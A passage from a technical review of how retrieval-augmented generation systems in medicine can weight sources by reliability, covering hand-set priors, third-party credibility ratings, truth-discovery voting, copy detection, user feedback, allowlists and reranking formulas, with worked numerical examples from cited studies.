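A source's silence is a separate matter. Dong and colleagues give the programs that extract facts one weight for reporting a fact and another for failing to report it. The same idea works for drug references. Suppose a compendium lists 60% of the drug pairs that are really dangerous and 20% of those that are not. The weights in favor of danger are then:

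Pair listed: ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10

Pair not listed: ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69

Neither is strong. When the only evidence of safety is silence, the system should search again.

### Priors set by hand

Most designers have no accuracy study for most of their sources, so they choose the reliability values themselves. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon publish their full table of values. The last column, added here, gives the log-odds weight each value would imply if it were a real probability.

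| Source type | Hand-set prior | Implied log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Government | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Organization report | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 0 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call the values assumptions and say that nobody has validated them against an independent measure of credibility. They multiply similarity scores by these values, so a forum post's 0.40 only lowers its ranking. A designer should not reuse the values as probabilities. If a vote on a yes-or-no question treated 0.40 as the probability that the post is right, the post would count as evidence against its own claim. A post saying to see a doctor about blood in the stool would then count as a reason not to go.

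They did test on four queries how much the ranking depended on the gap between the highest and lowest values, but that test can't show whether 0.40 is the right value for a forum. They also tried updating the values after each query, using a signal that mostly rewarded source types for relevance. After ten queries, peer-reviewed work had reached 1.00 and government sources 0.995. These values no longer measured accuracy, and a prior of 1.00 would give every journal article infinite weight in a log-odds vote.

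Bâra and Oprea set their priors by study design instead of publisher. A meta-analysis gets 1.00, a randomized trial 0.90, a cohort or other observational study 0.70, a case report 0.35 and expert opinion 0.25. Their system multiplies the prior by a language model's rating of the study's methods. A case report in a medical journal gets 0.95 in the publisher-based table but 0.35 in this one. Study design is the better guide to a treatment's effect. But the first evidence of a rare side effect is often a case report, and a low weight could cause the model to overlook it.

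One entry in their table looks like a mistake. A study that the system can't classify gets 0.60, while a cross-sectional study gets 0.55, so a cross-sectional study would score higher if its abstract didn't mention its design.

A single reliability score makes such problems hard to see. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents, with separate fields for the tier of the source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. The tiers are not a validated grading system either, but the separate fields can show that an official guideline makes a weak recommendation from poor evidence. The records also include the patient population and region, which a system needs when two guidelines differ because they cover different patients.

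### Ratings from other organizations

A designer can also use existing ratings, such as those from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate websites. Its *News Reliability Ratings* advertises scores for more than 35,000 sources and lists AI providers among the company's users. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail tests worth 100 points in total. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points, and gathering and presenting information responsibly is worth 18. The rest cover corrections, the separation of news from opinion, headlines, ownership, advertising, editors and authors.

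NewsGuard's score measures journalistic practice, so a score of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of a site's statements are correct. A site that failed only the test on false content would score 78, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". It would probably also fail the test on responsible presentation, but it would still score 60 and be labeled "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate health site that never publishes corrections would lose 12.5 points. The test on false content treats serious falsehoods differently from minor slips, as a reliability prior should. But NewsGuard doesn't score platforms where users post with little vetting, so its ratings can't help with forums. It also rates entire sites, not individual articles, as Microsoft points out to teachers who use the ratings.

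Wikipedia's editors keep a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which records their consensus on whether a publication is fit to cite in an encyclopedia. It can rate a source separately by subject or period, as it does with CNET, so it fits the idea of separate cells better than a single score for the whole site does. But it covers only sources that editors have repeatedly argued about. A specialist drug reference that nobody has disputed may be missing, so a system that treated absence as evidence of unreliability would penalize some of the least controversial sources.

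Researchers have also merged several ratings into one. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) combines NewsGuard, Wikipedia's list and others into labels for 5,332 news domains. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a composite of six databases covering 11,520 domains. Merging reduces the effect of individual raters' quirks, but the result still lacks information that none of them measured, such as how often a site is right about drug interactions.

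*Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (National Academy of Medicine, 2021) proposes three principles for judging health sources. A source should follow the best scientific evidence available at the time, limit the influence of conflicts of interest, and disclose its errors and limitations. These are the views of the paper's expert authors, not of the Academy. Members of the public had asked for a simple rating system, but the authors decline to set a numerical threshold because the attributes they list are not equally important. A designer who turns the principles into a score is therefore going against their advice. YouTube, which had an interest in such a standard, sponsored the project, though its staff attended only part of the first meeting. The paper covers US government bodies and nonprofits, and a second National Academy of Medicine paper extends the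 approach to companies and individuals.

These ratings are best used to set the prior. A designer could check a sample of medical statements from highly rated sites and another from poorly rated ones, then use each group's measured accuracy as the mean of its Beta prior. If the two groups are equally accurate, the rating is useless for this purpose.

### Rating institutions or content

Rating institutions is popular mainly because it saves work. The National Academy of Medicine paper rates sources so that nobody has to evaluate every piece of information separately. A source's record also provides evidence that a passage may lack. For example, "take 100 mg" and "take 65 mg" look equally plausible, and knowing that one comes from a carefully edited compendium helps in choosing between them.

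But the same paper calls a source's credibility "at most, an indicator of information quality". It gives the examples of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which were both slow to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. A system that gave both agencies a prior near 1 would have treated their agreement as almost conclusive and rejected the correct claims of researchers who disagreed.

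Institutional standing is also a weak guide to what is on the page. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, examined 615 web pages that ChatGPT had cited in answers to health questions. Only 13.3% of the pages from medical institutions listed references, compared with all of the encyclopedia pages. Statements that a medical professional had reviewed the page appeared on 71.1% of commercial health pages, 49.5% of those from medical institutions and 13.4% of government ones. Scoring by references would put Wikipedia ahead of the hospitals, scoring by medical review would put commercial sites first, and scoring by institution would favor hospitals and government. Jacques and colleagues did not check whether the pages were accurate, so their data can't show which ranking is best.

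*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that a curated collection can't cover every question. A search of the open web finds something on almost anything, but the quality is uneven. If a system uses only trusted institutions, a patient who wants to know how others cope with a side effect may find nothing useful.

Rating content avoids these problems, but if a language model does the rating, it may make the same mistakes as the model that writes the answer. Institutional ratings are a reasonable starting point if evidence can overrule them. Suppose a respected institution starts at Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.90, and researchers then find that only 45 of 60 statements in one cell are correct. The estimate falls to 54/70, or 0.77, whereas it would stay at 0.90 in a table set by hand, and the weight of the institution's vote drops from 2.20 to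 1.22.

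## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Checking statements by hand is slow, and for most websites nobody has done it. Truth discovery methods estimate reliability without knowing the correct answers. If many sources answer the same questions, those that usually give the best-supported answers are probably the most accurate. But working out which answers have the best support requires knowing which sources to trust. Truth discovery methods therefore guess the answers, score the sources against those guesses, and use the scores to guess again.

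### Three rounds on a small table

In this invented example, five sources each give the starting dose of five drugs, in milligrams.

| Drug | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In round 1, every source has one vote, and the winning doses are 10, 50, 5, 100 and 40. Each source's score, w, is the share of its doses that match the winners. Its weight in the next round is v = Nw − 1, which here is 5w − 1.

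| Round | Weights of A, B, C, D, E | Votes on drug 5 | Scores of A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40 mg wins 3 to 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 20 mg wins 6 to 5 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 20 mg wins 8 to 2 | No change |

The answer for drug 5 flips in round 2 because C, D and E did badly on the other drugs. Nothing changes in round 3, so the procedure stops.

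A and B agree on all five drugs, but this doesn't prove that 20 mg is right. They could both be accurate, or one could have copied the other.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong and colleagues developed at Google, assigns each answer a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. It assumes that each question has one true answer and n false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A, and each false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Every source starts at A = 0.8. The method computes the probability of each answer from the sources that give it, then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives. It repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

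The programs that extract facts from web pages also make mistakes, and Dong and colleagues found that these were far more common than mistakes on the pages themselves. In their example, five programs extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight pages. Four pages give the United States, two give Kenya, and two don't give his nationality. But some programs misread pages, and the five together report each country 12 times, so counting reports would give a tie. The method first estimates what each page states, giving little weight to the error-prone programs, and then compares the pages. It gives the United States a probability of 99.5%.

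The same separation protects a page's score. If c is the probability that the page really states a fact and p is the probability that the fact is true, the page's new accuracy is:

A = Σ(c × p) / Σc

Suppose that the programs extract three facts from a page. The page certainly states the first two, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being true. The third is probably a misreading, with a probability of only 0.1 that the page states it (c = 0.1) and 0.05 that it is true (p = 0.05). A plain average would give the page an accuracy of 0.58, while the formula, which weights each fact by c, gives 1.705/2.1, or 0.81. In a RAG system, the language model reads the sources. If it overlooks the word "not" in a drug compendium, a method that doesn't separate reading errors from source errors would lower its estimate of the compendium's accuracy.

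Dong and colleagues computed scores for 119 million pages, and the scores had almost no relation to how many other sites linked to those pages. They also checked ten facts from each of 100 websites that scored above 0.9. They rejected 12 of the sites for stating mostly trivial facts, but none for stating false ones. A site about Hindi films, for example, might mainly list the films' language as Hindi. A health site could similarly earn a high score by saying that aspirin is a painkiller and still be unreliable about doses, which is another reason to score each kind of question separately.

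### Reliability-Aware RAG

Hwang and colleagues brought the voting procedure into RAG under the name Reliability-Aware RAG. Before anyone uses the system, it generates test questions from the sources' documents. A document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, leads to a question about what causes COVID-19. The system then takes these steps:

1. It searches each source separately, and the language model writes one answer per source, or "I don't know" if the passages don't contain one.
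2. A filter compares each answer with the passages behind it and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know".
3. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "24 hours" and "one day" count as one answer.
4. The sources vote, with equal weights at first.
5. Each source's reliability w becomes the share of its answers that matched the winners. Questions it didn't answer don't count.
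6. The system converts w to a weight, v = Nw − 1, and returns to step 4 until the weights stop changing.

The filter is needed because language models often answer from memory. When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a small model, only irrelevant passages, it still answered 26% of trivia questions correctly and made up answers to another 23%. Without a filter, the source would get credit for the correct answers and blame for the invented ones, although its documents contained neither. The filter cut the two figures to 4% and 5%. When the passages were factual, it also discarded some good answers, which lowered the share of correct answers from 96.4% to 94.3%. In a test with one good source and four hostile ones that rarely had anything relevant, the filter raised the system's accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%. Weights based on the sources' true reliability would have given 54.1%.

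The conversion from w to v works well for a few sources but not for many. With nine sources, one with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 7.1 and one with a reliability of 0.1 gets −0.1, so bad sources have almost no influence. With 1,000 sources, the weights are 899 and 99, so ten bad sources that agree can outvote a good one. Hwang and colleagues note that a designer can cap N when there are many sources.

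When a user asks a question, the system goes down its list of sources from the most reliable to the least, skips any that have no relevant answer, and stops when it has four answers. It then takes a weighted vote among them. With ten sources, this method had an accuracy of 0.727, compared with 0.663 when the system used the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance. In these tests each source had documents on only 60% of questions, so four sources chosen without checking for relevance would supply 2.4 answers on average. Using all ten sources raised accuracy slightly further, to 0.744. With 1,000 sources, selection cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and lowered accuracy only from 0.780 to 0.768.

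### Tests with simulated and real sources

Hwang and colleagues built their simulated sources from standard question sets. They had a language model paraphrase true passages and write false ones, with nine different wrong answers to each question. In the hardest test there were nine sources. Honest ones gave true information 90% of the time and hostile ones 10% of the time. The system estimated reliability from 200 questions and then answered 1,400 others. These are its results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

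| Hostile sources among nine | Ordinary RAG | Unweighted vote | Reliability-Aware RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Weighting made no real difference with one hostile source. With seven, it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over an unweighted vote and did as well as a system given each source's true reliability. Much of the remaining loss was unavoidable because neither of the two honest sources had a relevant document for about 16% of the questions.

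Voting could pick out two honest sources among seven hostile ones because the hostile sources didn't coordinate. Each hostile source picked its wrong answers at random from nine options, so any two that were wrong on the same question agreed only about one time in nine, while honest sources usually agreed with each other. Real misinformation is often the same claim repeated on many sites. If all seven hostile sources had given the same wrong answer to each question, they would have won most of the early votes and received the highest scores.

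Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimation step on real claims by two politicians and on 244 posts from an account on X that shares breaking news. For each claim, the system searched Google News and asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, whether the claim was true. The researchers used PolitiFact's verdicts as the correct answers for the politicians' claims and checked the X posts themselves.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Claims judged correctly |
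|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| X account | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The ranking is right, but all three estimates are closer to one half than the actual values. Random misjudgments have this effect because they count some of a good source's true claims as false and some of a bad source's false claims as true. If the system misjudged true and false posts equally often, an accuracy of 79.5% would turn an actual reliability of 0.738 into an estimate of about 0.64. This kind of estimate is therefore likely to underrate good sources and overrate bad ones.

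The politicians may also have been easy cases, because a news search for a well-known false claim can return articles in which fact-checkers have already judged it. The system did worse on the X account's posts, which were too recent for much corroboration.

### Three copies against a better source

In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) give an example in which five sources state where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all of them. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 added a mistake of its own. The last two rows, added here, compare each source's true accuracy with its score after one round of unweighted voting.

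| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
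| True accuracy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score after round 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The three matching sources win the votes on Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, and all three answers are wrong. More rounds make the problem worse. In round 2, the five sources have weights of 1, 0, 4, 4 and 3, so the wrong answer for Dewitt, which had won by 3 to 2, now wins by 11 to 1, and the worst source has twice the score of the best one.

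If sources 3, 4 and 5 share a single vote, the method works again. Sources 1 and 2 win on Dewitt and Halevy, and sources 1 and 3 win on Stonebraker. The three-way tie on Carey then goes to source 1, which has matched every other winner.

Copying is hard to detect from agreement alone, because two good sources will often agree when both are right. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, on questions with ten possible wrong answers. If they are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.4%, of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the figure is about 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two sources that share four values, including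 false ones, have a 0.00004 probability of being independent. For two sources that share four true values, the probability is 0.79.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested the approach on 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. An unweighted vote was right for 71 of them, weighting by accuracy for 79, correcting for copying for 83, and doing both for 87. When only the ten most-copied stores voted, they were right 58% of the time.

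### When discounting copies backfires

Detecting copied sources by their shared mistakes is circular, because it requires knowing which answers are mistakes. If the copies win the vote, their shared errors are treated as correct. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, demonstrated this by adding a group of simulated voters that always gave the same wrong answer. Once the group was in the majority, a correction based on shared mistakes got about 46% of questions right, while one based on where the voters came from got about 86%. The second correction did better because it counted the whole group as one vote whether or not the group was winning.

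Berti-Equille gave a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects to 13 question-answering programs built on five small language models. Six of the programs used the same weak model and were right less than half the time. An unweighted vote scored 62.4%. A classical method that estimates reliability from agreement scored only 50.0% and ranked the programs nearly backwards, with the six weak ones on top. Counting programs that share a model as roughly one vote raised the score to 71.6%. The same arithmetic applies when the sources are documents rather than language models.

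The correction can also make results worse. Berti-Equille repeated the test with many smaller groups of programs. When the largest family was also the most accurate, counting it as one vote usually did worse than an unweighted vote. Neither of the two statistics Berti-Equille tried could predict when this would happen.

In medicine, the largest group of agreeing sources is often the reliable one, because it consists of references that follow the official drug label. Merging these references into one vote is safe if that vote has a high weight. But agreement methods usually give all sources equal weight at first, so after merging, a few unrelated forums could outvote the label and every reference based on it. A system that merges references should therefore set the merged vote's initial weight using studies of their accuracy.

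Recording where each source gets its information also helps. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that several sources may copy from the same original and that copying can pass through intermediaries. It also describes methods that use the history of updates to detect copying. If one site's text always changes a few days after another's, the first site is probably copying the second, even if neither has made a mistake.

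### Outdated beliefs and correct minorities

Independent sources can also share an error because they all contain information that is out of date. Suppose that a regulator lowers a drug's maximum dose and one reference updates its entry at once. Until the others do the same, the updated reference disagrees with the majority, and scoring by agreement counts its correct entry as an error. If this happens on 3 of 40 test questions, an otherwise perfect score drops to 0.925.

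Banzi and colleagues followed five clinical summary services, and after nine months four of them were still far behind the fifth, DynaMed, in citing important new reviews. Whenever a new review changed the advice, an agreement score computed in that period could have penalized DynaMed for being ahead. A copy detector could make matters worse by treating the old dose in the slower references as a shared mistake and flagging them as copies of each other. Comparing only entries revised after the latest label change would avoid both problems.

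Agreement scores also go out of date. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery works on a whole collection of claims at once, while a live system may have to settle a single claim immediately. Hwang and colleagues computed their scores in advance, which took almost 15 hours for 1,000 sources on one graphics processor. If someone hacks a trusted account the next day, the account keeps its good score until the next run.

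### Learning from users' feedback

A system can update its reliability scores using feedback from users on its answers. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, in which many owners each control their own documents. The system estimates how much each retrieved document contributed to an answer, for example by removing sentences and measuring how much the answer changes. It adds that amount to the reliability score of the document's source if the user marks the answer correct, and subtracts it if the user marks the answer wrong. When the model ignores the documents and answers from memory, the reliability score stays the same and a separate usefulness score falls.

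Lu and colleagues tested this on six simulated sources with increasing amounts of corrupted text. When all six covered the same documents, feedback raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 30.6% to 42.7%, close to the 44.2% it reached with clean sources. When each source had different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the system favored the cleanest source even when that source didn't contain the answer. Medical sources are more like the second case, since a drug compendium and a patient forum cover different topics.

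The scores also grow with use. If every document contributes equally, a source that is right in 600 of 1,000 answers gains 200 points, while one that is right in all of its 50 answers gains 50, so the less accurate source gets the higher score. Dividing each source's score by its number of answers would fix this.

A harder problem is that the tests used questions with known answers, so the feedback was presumably always correct. Patients can tell whether an answer was clear and addressed their question, but usually not whether a dose was right. Someone who takes ibuprofen with lisinopril and feels fine may mark the forum's reassurance as correct, although only a blood test would show early kidney damage. The blockchain protects the scores from tampering but does not correct mistaken ratings.

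Thanks from other users have the same weakness. Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2014) warn in *People on Drugs* that forum members can earn thanks for being compassionate while giving incorrect information. Ratings from pharmacists or doctors who look up the answer would be much more useful, but the system would then rely on checked answers, which this method is meant to do without.

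### Specialized topics and medicine

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to specialized topics, which have few references to cross-check, and suggest turning to expert knowledge. Much of medicine has this problem. Most of the drug interactions that Shareef and colleagues collected appeared in only one of three references. In these cases, a vote has nothing to compare unless omissions count as votes against an interaction. Counting them that way lowers the score of the most thorough reference, as happened when Rothgeb and colleagues scored references against the majority.

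Sources can agree on a common question because they copied from the same place. Dozens of pages will say that NSAIDs can harm the kidneys, but many of them probably took this from the same drug label. Their agreement shows that they copied accurately, but it is weak evidence of how reliable they are on anything else.

Medicine, however, has drug labels and guidelines to check claims against, and even partial use of them helps a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to identify real drug side effects from 2.8 million health forum posts, using Mayo Clinic's lists as the truth. Ranking side effects by how often people mentioned them was about 58% accurate. A model that jointly estimated the trustworthiness of users, posts and claims reached 82%, but it had learned from expert labels on 80% of the side effects. An ordinary classifier with the same labels and the same information about users and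 language reached 78%, so joint estimation added only about 4 points of the 24-point gain. The researchers also counted rare side effects as false, even those on Mayo Clinic's lists, so a patient who correctly reported one would have lost credibility.

Two other results support this. Dong and colleagues based each source's starting reliability estimate on its agreement with Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of setting it to 0.8. This cut the average squared error of their final probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054, although Freebase also supplied most of the test labels. In Berti-Equille's exam, a single program chosen using 20 questions with known answers scored 80.5%, while counting programs with the same underlying model as roughly one vote scored 71.1%.

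A medical system can't use only the best source, because no source covers everything. But it can start with priors from accuracy studies and adjust them slightly based on how much the sources agree. Checking twenty statements per source would be enough to tell a poor forum from a good compendium, but not to tell a compendium that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time. The expected numbers of errors would be 1 and 0.4, which are too close to distinguish.

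Disagreement between sources can show where further checks would be most useful. The three references that Shareef and colleagues compared disagreed on the severity of 68 of their 107 shared interactions. A pharmacist who wanted to rank the references should start with those 68. Checking the other 39 might reveal an error that all three share, but it couldn't show which reference is better.

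## Applying the weights when ranking and answering

A retrieval system can apply its weights at four points between the search and the answer.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A list of permitted sites | Passages from those sites only |
| Reranking | A similarity score for each passage and a prior for its source | The same passages in a new order, of which the model reads the top few |
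| Labels or altered attention | Passages, each with a credibility rating | One answer that should lean on the better-rated passages |
| Vote | One answer per source, and a weight for each source | The answer with the largest total weight, and its margin |

An allowlist acts first and can cost the most coverage, because no later step can bring back a passage that the system never retrieved.

### Allowlists

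*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested an allowlist on three models from Perplexity, an AI search company. The researchers used 130 neurology questions, half asking for facts and half describing a patient. Each model answered every question four times using the whole web and four times using only aan.com and neurology.org, the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The researchers also asked OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that searches only biomedical literature, the same questions. Two neurologists graded all 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

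| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |
| OpenEvidence (own index) | – | 82% |

The allowlist did less to prevent the worst answers. The graders marked an answer "inaccurate" if it was partly incomplete or had minor errors, and "wrong" if it was incorrect or potentially harmful. When the basic model used the open web, 11.7% of its answers were wrong. The allowlist cut that share by a third according to the paper's text, or by nearly half according to its average scores. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so almost all their improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct.

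The larger problem is that the researchers wrote the questions from the Academy's guidelines, which are published on the same two sites, so the allowlist sent each model to the source of the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they paraphrased some of the questions and that OpenEvidence, which searches a much wider literature, did about as well. But OpenEvidence's index also leaves out blogs and news sites, and it scored only one to three points higher than the two stronger Perplexity models did on the open web. If the main benefit came from removing poor sources, OpenEvidence should have had a bigger lead. This comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenEvidence doesn't disclose which model it uses. As a better test, the researchers suggest asking the same questions with European neurology guidelines on the allowlist.

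The study shows that when a designer knows which site has the answer, searching only that site works better than searching the whole web. It can't show that a list of generally reputable sites would help as much. It also can't show how much coverage is lost by restricting the search, because the allowed sites covered every question.

A rough calculation shows how large that cost could be. Suppose a system declines every question that its allowed sites don't cover. Sonar-Pro was right 79.8% of the time without the list and 87.7% with it, so the list produces more correct answers only if it covers at least this share of questions:

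0.798 / 0.877 ≈ 91%

For the basic model, the figure is 0.604 / 0.781, or 77%, so a weaker model can use a narrower list. The calculation assumes the open web works equally well for the questions the list leaves out. It also treats declining to answer as no better than a wrong answer, although in medicine declining is usually better.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, two Llama models did better on all five kinds of question when they searched a mixture of journal abstracts, clinical guidelines, textbooks, clinical summaries and Wikipedia. Their accuracy on difficult published cases fell when the researchers narrowed the collection to medical references alone or Wikipedia alone.

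Choosing the list of allowed sites separately for each question is one way to limit the loss. Masanneck and colleagues proposed but did not test a small model that picks the sites according to the medical field, the type of question and who is asking. A question about a dose would go to drug compendia, and one about living with a tremor could go to patient forums. If the small model misclassified the question, the larger one would search the wrong sites with no indication of the error.

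### Multiplying similarity by a prior

Reranking keeps every source in the collection. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested it on 120 health documents and ten queries. Ten of the documents were false ones that they had written themselves and labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. For each query, their system took the 15 most similar documents, multiplied each similarity by the hand-set prior for its source type, and kept the top five:

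score = similarity × prior

A journal article has a prior of 0.95 and a forum post 0.40, so a post outranks an article only if its similarity is more than about 2.4 times as high. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, an article with a similarity above about 0.42 beats every forum post. Real similarity scores are usually much closer together. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (DeMarco, 2026) lists five passages about exercise and heart disease with similarities from 0.73 to 0.77. With scores this close, the prior almost always ranks forum posts below journal articles.

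The ban lifts when the shortlist runs out of better sources. If only three of the 15 candidates come from journals or government sites, lower-rated documents fill the other two places. This may explain why the method did little against the false documents:

| Across all ten queries | Similarity only | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the top five | 0.48 (24 of 50 places) | 0.72 (36 of 50) |
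| False documents in the top five | 0.32 (16 of 50) | 0.28 (14 of 50) |

The number of false documents fell in four queries, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Even with the priors, every query returned at least one false document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the priors pushed out harmless documents of other low-rated types in the two queries where the number rose. For example, a sound AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.240, and a false forum post with a similarity of 0.62 scores 0.62 × 0.40 = 0.248. The false post moves ahead because its source type has the higher prior.

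The researchers counted a document as relevant if it matched the query's topic, so the rise in relevant documents does not show that the retrieved documents were more accurate. The rise may also be partly due to how they built the test. Their rule for updating the priors refers to the source types "expected" to be relevant to a query, which suggests that the relevant documents came mostly from types that already had higher priors. They ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory.

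The test was also easy because the false documents were labelled with their true source types. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of better sources, the priors were less effective at keeping them out. A system should therefore determine the source type from a web address or a registry that it controls, and ignore the document's own description of itself.

An optional step in the same system could make disguise even easier. It raises a document's prior when the most similar documents, its neighbors, have high priors. The step adds a tenth of each neighbor's prior times its similarity. If a forum post had three journal articles as neighbors, each with a similarity of 0.8, its prior would rise from 0.40 to 0.63. But a false post can differ from an accurate article by a single number, so this step also raises the priors of good imitations. Its effect in the experiment was marginal.

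### Gentler formulas

A designer who wants the source to influence the ranking without deciding it can bring the priors closer together. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon cut the gap between their highest and lowest priors from 0.65 to 0.25 on four of their queries. Relevant documents then took 11 of the 20 top places, compared with 16 for the original priors and 10 for similarity alone. The narrower priors barely changed the result from similarity alone, which suggests that similarities in their collection varied more than in DeMarco's example. How strongly a given set of priors affects the ranking depends on the collection and the encoder.

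Another option is a weighted sum, where a is the share of the score that comes from similarity:

score = a × similarity + (1 − a) × prior

To draw level with a journal article, a forum post now needs a fixed amount of extra similarity, equal to (1 − a)/a times the difference between the priors. For priors of 0.95 and 0.40, that gives:

| Share from similarity (a) | Extra similarity the forum post needs |
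|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 |

Weighting similarity and the prior equally is about as strict as multiplying them. If the similarities range from 0.73 to 0.77, a forum post can outrank a more reliable source only with the weights in the last row. Raising the prior to a small power also reduces its influence. With similarity × prior^0.1, the post needs to be 9% more similar to the query, compared with 2.4 times as similar under plain multiplication.

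Multiplying a passage's relevance score by its source's prior makes sense if the score is a probability. If a reranker could estimate the chance that a passage answers the question, the product would be the chance that the passage is both relevant and correct, assuming the two are independent. A forum post (prior 0.4) with a 90% chance of being relevant would score 0.36. It would rank above an article (prior 0.95) with a 30% chance (0.285) and below one with a 40% chance (0.38). Cosine similarity is not such a probability, because an off-topic passage may still score 0.6. To get usable probabilities, the designer would need a few hundred passages that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant.

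Whichever formula the designer chooses, they should tune its strength on questions with known answers by counting the false statements in the final answers. Tuning it for topical relevance would repeat the weakness of the experiment above.

### Ranking by what a passage contains

A source's prior is the same for all of its passages, so some researchers score the passages themselves. DeMarco proposes "factual density", roughly the number of facts per word. A language model extracts the factual claims from a passage and gives each a score between 0.2 and 1.0. The system adds up the scores, divides by the number of words, and compares the result with those of other passages of similar length. Half of the final ranking score comes from this comparison and half from similarity. DeMarco's company sells the scoring software.

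The score measures how specific and checkable a claim is, although the paper describes these claims as verified. DeMarco states that a claim can score 1.0 and still be false. The method may even put careful medical writing at a disadvantage, because the model has instructions to discard hedged language. A drug label's statement that NSAIDs "may" harm the kidneys could score lower than a precise but invented percentage in a post.

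Over 11 queries, only 8 of the 55 top passages ranked by factual density were relevant, compared with 15 for similarity and 10 for a keyword search. On one query, about exercise and heart disease, factual density filled all five top places with Cochrane reviews, compared with two of five for similarity. The system gave the right verdict on 4 of the 11 claims whichever method it used. Eleven queries are too few to show that factual density is harmful, but these results give no reason to use it.

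Another problem with the formula is that multiplying by a source weight can favor the less reliable source. A passage with below-average density has a negative score, and a smaller weight raises that score. At a density score of −1, a source with a weight of 0.90 gets −0.90 and ranks above a source with a weight of 1.00, which gets −1.00.

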